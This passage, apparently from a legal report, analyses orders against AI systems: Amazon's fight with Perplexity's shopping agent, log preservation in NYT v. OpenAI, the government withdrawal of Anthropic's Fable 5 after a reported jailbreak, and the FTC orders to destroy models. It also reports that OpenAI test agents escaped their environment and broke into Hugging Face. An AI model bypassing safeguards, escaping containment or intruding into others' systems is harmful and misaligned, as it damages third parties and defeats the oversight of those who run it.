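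A contract claim is not necessarily easier. Amazon's Conditions of Use bind the customers who accepted them, so Amazon has to show that Perplexity also accepted them or that it wrongfully induced its users to break them. The accounts that Perplexity allegedly managed for "Buy with Pro" might help show acceptance, because whoever opened them presumably agreed to the conditions. But that would not show that Perplexity breached the conditions with every purchase made through Comet.

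The same weekend, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, instead of suing. The block began on the evening of September 20, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Constantin notes that Meta had already said Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they go into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing them.

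Amazon detected Muse even though it carried no label, so labels make blocking easier but are not always necessary. Blocking alone can fail, however. If Amazon's account is accurate, its barrier against Comet in August 2025 lasted less than a day. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well. These companies are large and have reputations to protect, so they are probably less likely than an unknown developer to disguise their agents after a clear refusal.

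Other stores admit agents on agreed terms. Wu gives the example of Shopify, whose software runs many online shops and now lets agents find products and pay through its own checkout. Amazon's own agent, "Buy for Me", buys products from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. If a site's objection were enough to make an agent's visit hacking, any of those retailers could use the same law against Amazon.

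### Whom should an order name?

A court could easily enforce an order against Perplexity. The company had an office in the same city as the court, hired lawyers and appeared, and could have stopped the conduct from its own servers. That was not enough to justify an order, because the Ninth Circuit decided that Amazon probably had no claim against Perplexity under the hacking laws. A court can order a company to change its software only if the plaintiff is likely to prove that the company itself, not just its customers, is violating the plaintiff's rights.

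Amazon could sue the customers instead. Unlike Binance, it knows their names, and it has their addresses. But it would need to find out which customers had used the Assistant, and each injunction would cover only one shopper.

An injunction against an individual shopper might still bind Perplexity if Amazon sent the company a copy. The operator in *Blockowicz* was not bound because it had done nothing new after the injunction. Perplexity's servers would choose new clicks each time the shopper used the agent, which looks more like active help. No court has tested this argument, and each injunction would stop the agent for only one customer.

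The ruling also gives developers a reason to run agents on their users' machines. Many agents already run elsewhere. Wu cites OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which has carried out tasks on its own virtual computer since July 2025. When such an agent visits a shop, the provider's machine contacts the shop's server directly, as in the eBay case. The panel's reasoning might not protect that provider, even if the user gave the same instruction and the agent bought the same charger.

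It is odd for a company's liability to depend on which computer sends the request. Wu proposes asking instead whom the agent is acting for. A provider would normally share the user's right to enter an account, but would lose that right if it used the visit for its own purposes, such as collecting prices for a rival shopping service. Under this test Perplexity would still have won on the evidence before the panel, and a court could act against a provider that exploited its users' logins, wherever the software ran. However, the site cannot see what the user asked for, so it would have to infer this from the requests that reached its servers, or sue first and obtain the provider's records.

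Amazon's Conditions of Use let it close the accounts of customers who send agents into its store, but Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had done so to anyone using the Assistant. Closing accounts would lose Amazon paying customers, and it would first have to identify which customers had sent an agent.

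## The New York Times v. OpenAI: orders to keep and hand over AI records

Amazon cannot see what a shopper asked Perplexity's agent to do, but Perplexity may have a record of it. The most extensive court fight over such records is the copyright case that the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The orders described here made OpenAI stop deleting certain conversations and then hand over 20 million others, but they did not switch off ChatGPT or change its answers.

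### Why the newspapers wanted the logs

The Times accuses the two companies of using its articles to build products that compete with it. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) lists other publishers that have since joined the case, including the Daily News and the Chicago Tribune. OpenAI's defense is fair use, which under US copyright law allows some copying without permission. One factor a judge weighs is whether the copying harms the market for the original.

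Output logs record what users typed and what ChatGPT answered, so they could show how often people got articles, or close substitutes, from it.

In a US civil case, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defense and "proportional to the needs of the case". To decide what is proportional, a judge weighs how important the evidence is, how much money is at stake, which side has access to the information, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. Because OpenAI was a defendant, the publishers could ask the court to order it to produce the logs, without the subpoena used for someone outside the case. Judge Sidney Stein hears the case in Manhattan, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides most disputes over evidence.

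### The order to stop deleting

OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. The publishers complained about this in January 2025. Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set the deleted chats aside or make them anonymous. She asked for the legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

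By May OpenAI had still not told Wang whether it would keep the chats voluntarily. Her *Order* (2025) of May 13 required the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that it already had tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add little. That is true only if the deleted conversations resemble the others. Her second *Order* (Wang, 2025), issued on May 16, repeated an example she had given in January, in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If many people did this, a sample of the remaining conversations would make copying look rarer than it was.

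Stein left the order in place on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright. This was a weak basis for keeping the deleted chats of an enormous number of people, almost all of whom had nothing to do with the case. A better argument is that a judge can lift the order later, but nobody can restore logs that OpenAI has destroyed.

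#### OpenAI's privacy objection

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) and said it conflicted with the company's promises to its users. The order covered people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and most businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, or API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

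Wang told OpenAI at a hearing on May 27 that the chats would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). Users had little say in the order, and Wang refused when one of them, Aidan Hunt, asked to join the case to object. The owners of computers infected with QakBot had no chance to object either.

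The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9, released OpenAI by agreement from keeping newly deleted data as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had named, many with names like those of news sites. The publishers presumably suspected these sites of using ChatGPT to rewrite articles.

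#### Records that never existed

The preservation order had a gap that matters for AI agents. Under agreements with some business customers, OpenAI never logs what they send or what the model returns. OpenAI pointed out that the order could not affect data the company did not store.

A court can sometimes go further and make a company start recording. In 2007 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to keep logs of its visitors' requests. The site had never saved these requests, but the judge held that they counted as evidence because they passed briefly through its servers' memory. TorrentSpy blocked American visitors instead of logging them. It later lost the case by default because it had destroyed other evidence, and the court awarded the film studios about $110 million. An AI company with a large American business would find it much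 harder to block its American users.

### The order to produce 20 million conversations

The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute narrowed to a sample of 20 million, and OpenAI spent two and a half months removing personal details from it. The publishers said OpenAI had agreed to hand over the whole sample, which OpenAI denied.

On November 7, 2025, Wang decided that handing over the sample was appropriate whichever side was right (Wang, in *Order*). She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the protective order, which restricts how lawyers may use evidence in the case, were not enough. She also pointed to a California case in which music publishers had obtained a sample of 5 million records from Anthropic. OpenAI had to deliver its own sample by November 14 or within seven days of finishing the de-identification.

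OpenAI proposed that it search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed on November 24, the company said the publishers had conceded that only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claim that ChatGPT repeats articles word for word. It also argued that the California case set no precedent because Anthropic had been willing to produce its records.

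MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5. A district judge can overturn a magistrate judge's ruling on evidence only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, and Stein found that Wang's orders were neither.

#### Relevance, burden and proportionality

The publishers needed conversations outside the 0.006 percent too, although that figure seems to support OpenAI's case. If OpenAI argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news, the publishers must be able to test that claim against ordinary chats. *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), in Data Privacy and Security Insider, notes that Wang considered logs without the publishers' content potentially relevant to fair use for this reason. If OpenAI had run the search itself, the publishers would also have had to trust its choice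 of search terms.

The size of the sample has a statistical explanation. OpenAI had earlier relied on Cochran's formula, which gives the sample size *n* needed to estimate how common something is:

*n* = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Here *p* is the share being estimated, *e* is the acceptable margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If half of all chats have some feature, a sample of 9,604 is enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point. But if ChatGPT copies an article in one chat out of 100,000, a sample of that size will probably contain no examples. A sample of 20 million will contain about 200, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14 percent of its value.

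OpenAI's argument about burden was weaker by November because it had already done most of the work. Wang weighed privacy separately and relied on three safeguards: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order. But a bigger sample would not have fixed the problem she had raised in May. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the 20 million conversations exclude temporary chats, deleted chats and those of Enterprise customers.

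#### What de-identification removes

OpenAI's process was meant to remove or mask names and other personal information, and OpenAI gave the publishers access under controls against copying and printing, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Masking works well on information with a recognizable form, such as email addresses and phone numbers, but less well on a person's story. Someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and a dispute with the local school may be easy to identify without a name.

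In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries for researchers, replacing each user's name with a number. Two New York Times reporters soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a post on the blog Techdirt, objects to Wang's order because of this kind of risk. The data are comparable, but the danger is less so, because AOL posted its file on the open internet, while the ChatGPT logs went to lawyers and experts whom a judge can punish for misusing them.

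On January 15, 2026, Wang called the volume of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and redact less, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*. The publishers put the number of automatic redactions at about 19 billion, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, a Russian news report based on Ars Technica's coverage. That would be an average of 950 per conversation.

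#### More logs and a request for sanctions

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, dating from before it introduced a filter to block copied text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). The publishers say they learned from the second deposition of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI privacy engineer, that the company had held two de-identified samples of chats since before the lawsuit, one of about 10 million and one of about 78 million. The publishers claim OpenAI had searched these samples for copied text while telling the court that such searches were very difficult.

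On July 9 the publishers asked for sanctions. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and replacing millions of the logs the publishers had requested. They want the court to exclude some of OpenAI's evidence and to accept that the deleted logs may have contained a great deal of copied news. OpenAI calls the accusations false and says the demands are an attempt to get at users' unrelated chats.

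Rule 37(e) governs electronic evidence that a party should have kept once it expected a lawsuit. A judge can tell a jury to assume that lost records were unfavorable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. Otherwise, the judge can order only what is needed to repair the harm. To get that jury instruction, the publishers therefore need to show more than a badly designed deletion policy. Publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

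### Warrants, subpoenas and government requests

The publishers obtained records in bulk because they were suing the company that held them. Police usually want one person's records, and the Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how they can get them from communications and storage providers. A subpoena is enough for basic details such as a name, address, login times and means of payment. For the content of messages, investigators generally need a warrant based on probable cause. They can also require the provider by letter to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they apply for an order.

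In October 2025, Forbes reported on the first known US warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts. An undercover agent had been chatting with the suspected administrator of child abuse websites, who mentioned some harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT. The warrant required OpenAI to hand over information about the user who had entered them, including that user's other conversations and payment details. Investigators seem to have identified the man mainly from things he had told the agent.

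For the first half of 2025, OpenAI reported 119 government requests for account information, 26 for the content of chats and one emergency request. Anthropic publishes similar reports. These counts omit demands from private litigants, so they do not include the 20 million conversations.

The 1986 act has no exception that lets a provider disclose message content in response to a private litigant's subpoena. Courts have not settled whether the act protects conversations with an AI model, particularly where the company may use them for training. In a civil case, it is easier to ask the user, who can normally export the chat history and must produce the relevant parts. A company running an agent would likewise have to produce the agent's records if the company were sued.

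### Are chats with an AI privileged?

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, two federal courts considered whether either protection covers conversations with a chatbot and reached different results.

Bradley Heppner, a financier charged with fraud in New York, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare documents about his defense. FBI agents seized his devices when they searched his home, and his lawyers tried to keep 31 of the documents from prosecutors. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected their claim. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it disclose users' data to the authorities. The work-product rule did not protect the documents either, because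 Heppner had acted on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer in Michigan without a lawyer, and the company wanted records of her use of ChatGPT. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti ruled that the records were protected as her work product. He regarded AI programs as tools, not persons, and found that she had not given up the protection by typing her thoughts into ChatGPT, since that happens only when someone reveals the material to an opponent or makes it likely that an opponent will see it.

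The rulings differ partly because telling an outsider normally destroys attorney-client privilege but not work-product protection. The courts also disagree about whether a person can create work product without a lawyer's direction. Patti has the stronger argument on that point in civil cases, because Rule 26 expressly covers documents prepared by a party. Neither ruling binds other courts.

### What records an agent leaves

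An agent produces more records than a chatbot, and they end up in more places. As with Perplexity's Assistant, the model only sends instructions, and the agent's software carries them out and reports back. The model provider may therefore have a log of the instructions and the reported results, while the website's log shows the requests it actually received.

| Record | Who usually holds it | How long |
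|---|---|---|
| Prompts and the model's replies | Model provider, operator | Often 30 days after deletion at OpenAI, and not at all under some business agreements |
| Tool calls, such as opening a page or running code | Operator, hosting firm, and the model provider if the software sends them back | As the operator and the firms choose |
| Logins and credentials used | The site, the firm that stores the passwords | As each firm chooses |
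| Payments | Bank, card company, shop | Five years for many records at US banks |

A court order or an expected lawsuit can extend these usual periods, which also vary between products. In 2025 OpenAI kept deleted chats and screenshots from Operator, its early web-browsing agent, for up to 90 days.

One record is usually not enough. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the payment record shows who paid, but not whether the customer asked for it. A site's login record normally looks the same whether the customer or the agent used the password, as Amazon complained about Comet. The provider's log can show which of them used it, if the log still exists. Some providers give operators only a summary of the model's written reasoning, so the provider may have the only full copy. Investigators need to combine the same records to trace an agent whose operator is unknown.

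#### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan, to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. A system's provider and the organization using it will each have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

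These duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

A general shopping or coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category, so the act would not require anyone to log its actions. The United States has no general federal equivalent. Six months is also a short time in a lawsuit. The publishers raised the deletion of ChatGPT logs more than a year after the Times sued.

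#### Models on the user's own machine

When someone runs an open-weight model on a personal computer, no provider receives the prompts, so a court can direct a warrant or preservation order only to the user. If the user's software keeps no log, or the user deletes it before expecting any dispute, it may be impossible to recover the reasons for the agent's actions.

Even when a user runs a model locally, websites record the visits, banks record the payments, and police can seize the computer, as they did with Heppner's devices. The user might have a better claim to confidentiality than Heppner did, because no outside company would have seen the conversation. A court could order the user to preserve and produce whatever is on the machine, but without a provider's copy it would have little to check the user's version against.

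## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: an order to withdraw deployed models

The orders in the New York Times case left ChatGPT running, but a government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. The US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without involving a judge. Fable 5, the one open to the public, stayed off for almost three weeks.

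### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored each conversation and blocked apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a cyberdefense program that had started in April with roughly fifty organizations.

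Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon told senior officials on the evening of June 11, according to the newsletter article *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*. At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a license to let any foreign national use either model, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

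Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, since an internet address shows only roughly where a customer is. It therefore disabled both models for everyone that night. Perez cites a report that the company had 90 minutes to do it. Anthropic's older models kept working.

### The dispute over the bypass

The government did not publish its reasons, but one official told Axios that the administration was alarmed by another company's claim to have jailbroken the model, or bypassed its safeguards. Officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a similar account. He said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the bypass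 could make a cyberweapon work. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's.

In July, a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

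Anthropic replied on the night of the order. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said Fable had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. It also argued that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

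Anthropic later tested that claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter that the capability was not unusual.

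If Amazon's report was all the government had, these tests are good evidence that the reported bypass gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code or address the officials' claim that the company had refused to pause. The failure of a safeguard within three days is also some reason to worry about the next failure, which might be worse. Officials have published nothing that would let outsiders judge how large that risk was.

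### How the models came back

Lutnick let Mythos 5 return first. On June 26 he allowed approved organizations and their foreign employees to use it, citing "significant progress" in daily talks (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1 (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations.

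In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It also offered officials earlier access to its most capable models so that they could test them before release. The original letter concerned foreign access, but the outcome also changed the model's safeguards and how Anthropic will release the next one. Perez notes that most rules on stopping AI barely cover how to restart it, and here Anthropic and the government had to work that out as they went.

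### A letter compared with a court order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Commerce has often sent such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. Kessler said such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications.

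| | Temporary restraining order from a US federal court | The June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge, when someone with a legal claim asks | The commerce secretary |
| Evidence | Sworn facts showing immediate and irreparable harm | Whatever the department finds persuasive |
| Reasons | The judge must state them in the order | Anthropic received no specific details |
| Duration | 14 days, and up to 14 more for good cause | Until the department lifts it |
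| Challenge | Ask the judge to dissolve it, on two days' notice | Apply for a license, negotiate or sue on narrow grounds |

The letter spared the government the work of preparing a lawsuit. A judge can also act within a day, as in the Coreflood case, but Amazon waited four months for its injunction against Perplexity, and Binance waited almost three weeks for its freezing order.

The bigger difference is that courts have less power to review the decision. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. The users who overturned the Tornado Cash sanctions relied on that act. Courts can still hear claims that an agency violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but these are harder to win.

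One company, the legal software maker Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a Spencer Fane notice from Legion's own lawyers. No judge has therefore decided whether the order was lawful.

#### Is using a model an export?

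The Commerce Department would have had some trouble defending the order. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But someone who uses Fable over the internet sees only its answers and never receives its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the same Commerce bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release of technology, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

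Commerce could reply that access to a model is enough to copy it. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay answers that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

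Lutnick also based the order on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to Canadians and Germans too. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible at first sight but adds that in January the House passed a bill to cover foreign remote access to American technology. The representatives presumably thought existing law did not cover it.

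### Whether this amounts to licensing

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI on June 2 that lets companies voluntarily submit their most capable models for up to 30 days of government testing before release. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the Fable directive was the mandatory approval that the order had ruled out. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a short list of partners at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited both the directive and this limited release as proof of an involuntary licensing system.

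Conner (2026) took the same view in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published on Lawfare in October. The administration had reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

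The government can fairly answer that no rule makes a company apply for permission, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under a voluntary agreement. But Kessler weakened that answer when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary path. A company that saw Fable withdrawn will probably treat a government request as a condition of release. Still, "licensing" is an imperfect description, because licensing systems normally have published criteria and a way to appeal, which this arrangement lacks.

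### Orders to destroy a model

Anthropic could bring Fable back in a day because the model still existed on its servers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and made firms destroy models built on data they should not have used.

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about face recognition, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used customers' photos to train face-recognition software for sale to other businesses. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete the photos of people who had left and any models or algorithms developed, even partly, with users' photos. It had 90 days to destroy the models and then had to send the FTC a statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so.

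Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use such systems for security for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and the models derived from them, and tell outside firms that had received them to do the same. It had to confirm the deletion under oath.

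Both orders depend on that oath because nobody outside a company can see whether it has deleted the last copy of a file. Anyone, by contrast, could check in seconds that Fable 5 was off. The FTC can demand records, and a former employee may report a lie. Those risks are probably enough to make a retailer with a reputation and a legal department comply, but an operator who never meant to obey would keep a copy.

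Destroying a model is also less of a punishment if the company has already replaced it. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said that before the FTC announced the settlement, it had launched a newer model that used none of the Ever data.

### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida is seeking a broader order, a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier asked the circuit court in Highlands County for the injunction on September 28.

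*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists Uthmeier's other requests, which would require OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, and stop misrepresenting how safe and accurate the chatbot is. Uthmeier also objects to features that make ChatGPT seem human, including its use of the first person. He cites as evidence incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked or entered other organizations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

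Uthmeier argues that OpenAI should welcome the order. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," his motion reads. Altman had endorsed a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on September 12 for evaluators inside the laboratories and coordinated checkpoints as models improve. But Altman supported a slowdown that would also bind OpenAI's rivals, whereas the injunction would bind only OpenAI.

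The requests about children and advertising are ordinary consumer protection, and OpenAI could carry them out by changing its product. The ban on development is much harder to justify. Uthmeier would have to connect the training of future models, most of it outside Florida, to harm that Florida consumers are suffering now. Florida, like the federal courts, requires specific terms in an injunction, and "independent guardrails" leaves open who must be independent and what the guardrails must do. Because training happens inside the company, a court would also need sworn reports or an outside monitor to check whether OpenAI was obeying.

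*AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reported on the motion the following day, when the court had not yet ruled.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Fable's withdrawal worked because one company that obeys American law controlled all access to it. Some customers used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but none of them had the weights, so they could not run it once access was cut off. Operators of agents built on Fable could still continue their work after the directive by switching to one of Anthropic's older models or a competitor's, though perhaps less capably.

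A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control, because downloaded copies keep working even if the developer later decides to withdraw the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A built-in shutdown mechanism like those some laws now require would not solve the problem, because anyone with a copy can try to remove it.

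In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 and removed it about a day later, explaining that they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the weights, and the license allowed them to share copies. They uploaded the model to Hugging Face again under their own accounts, and commercial services continued to offer it. Microsoft was willing and free to withdraw the model, but it could delete only its own copy.

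Legal demands have also had limited success in removing released model weights. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them publicly. Meta sent copyright notices that got some copies and download tools removed, but the files kept circulating on file-sharing networks.

An order could still make published weights harder to use. A court or agency could tell the developer to stop distributing them and websites to remove them. The largest open models also need expensive servers, so most users rent access from a hosting firm, and an order could name the large hosts because there are few of them. Such orders would reduce use without ending it, as the Tornado Cash listing did. They would work much less well against a model small enough to run on a laptop.

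Publishing a model's weights also creates legal obstacles to regulating it. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and that exemption fits published weights better than it fits Fable. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court decisions have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing system for them include free-speech protections.

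One of the eight models that reproduced Fable's exploit demonstration was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of other models in the Kimi K2 series. Anthropic could stop Fable's users from producing the exploit by retraining a classifier, but an order against a model with published weights would have to come before the first download to have the same effect.

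## The Hugging Face intrusion: agents with no known operator

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, whereas the Commerce Department had known which company to write to about Fable 5.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system. Its staff did not know which AI model the system used. They thought someone either had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or was running an open-weight model. In fact, the model's developer was running it with reduced safeguards to measure its hacking skills.

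OpenAI did not know this either. Willison (2026) reconstructed the events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a talk the company gave in August. On the day of the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 19 it discovered that agents had been attacking its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI then realized that its own agents were the intruder, four days after the disclosure and about a week after the break-in.

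### The legal response

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and the FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). No criminal charges have become public. Hugging Face chose to cooperate with OpenAI, and OpenAI said in its first public statement that the two companies were investigating together (OpenAI, 2026).

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Fifteen attorneys general, including Marshall, also wrote to the company. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that OpenAI preserve its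 records of the incident, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show that they were safe. Such a letter cannot force a company to stop testing, but it does warn the company to expect a lawsuit, which makes destroying records much riskier.

In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and asked OpenAI to hand over internal communications by October 1. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley also accused the company of giving outside investigators too little information.

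#### Why prosecutors would have trouble

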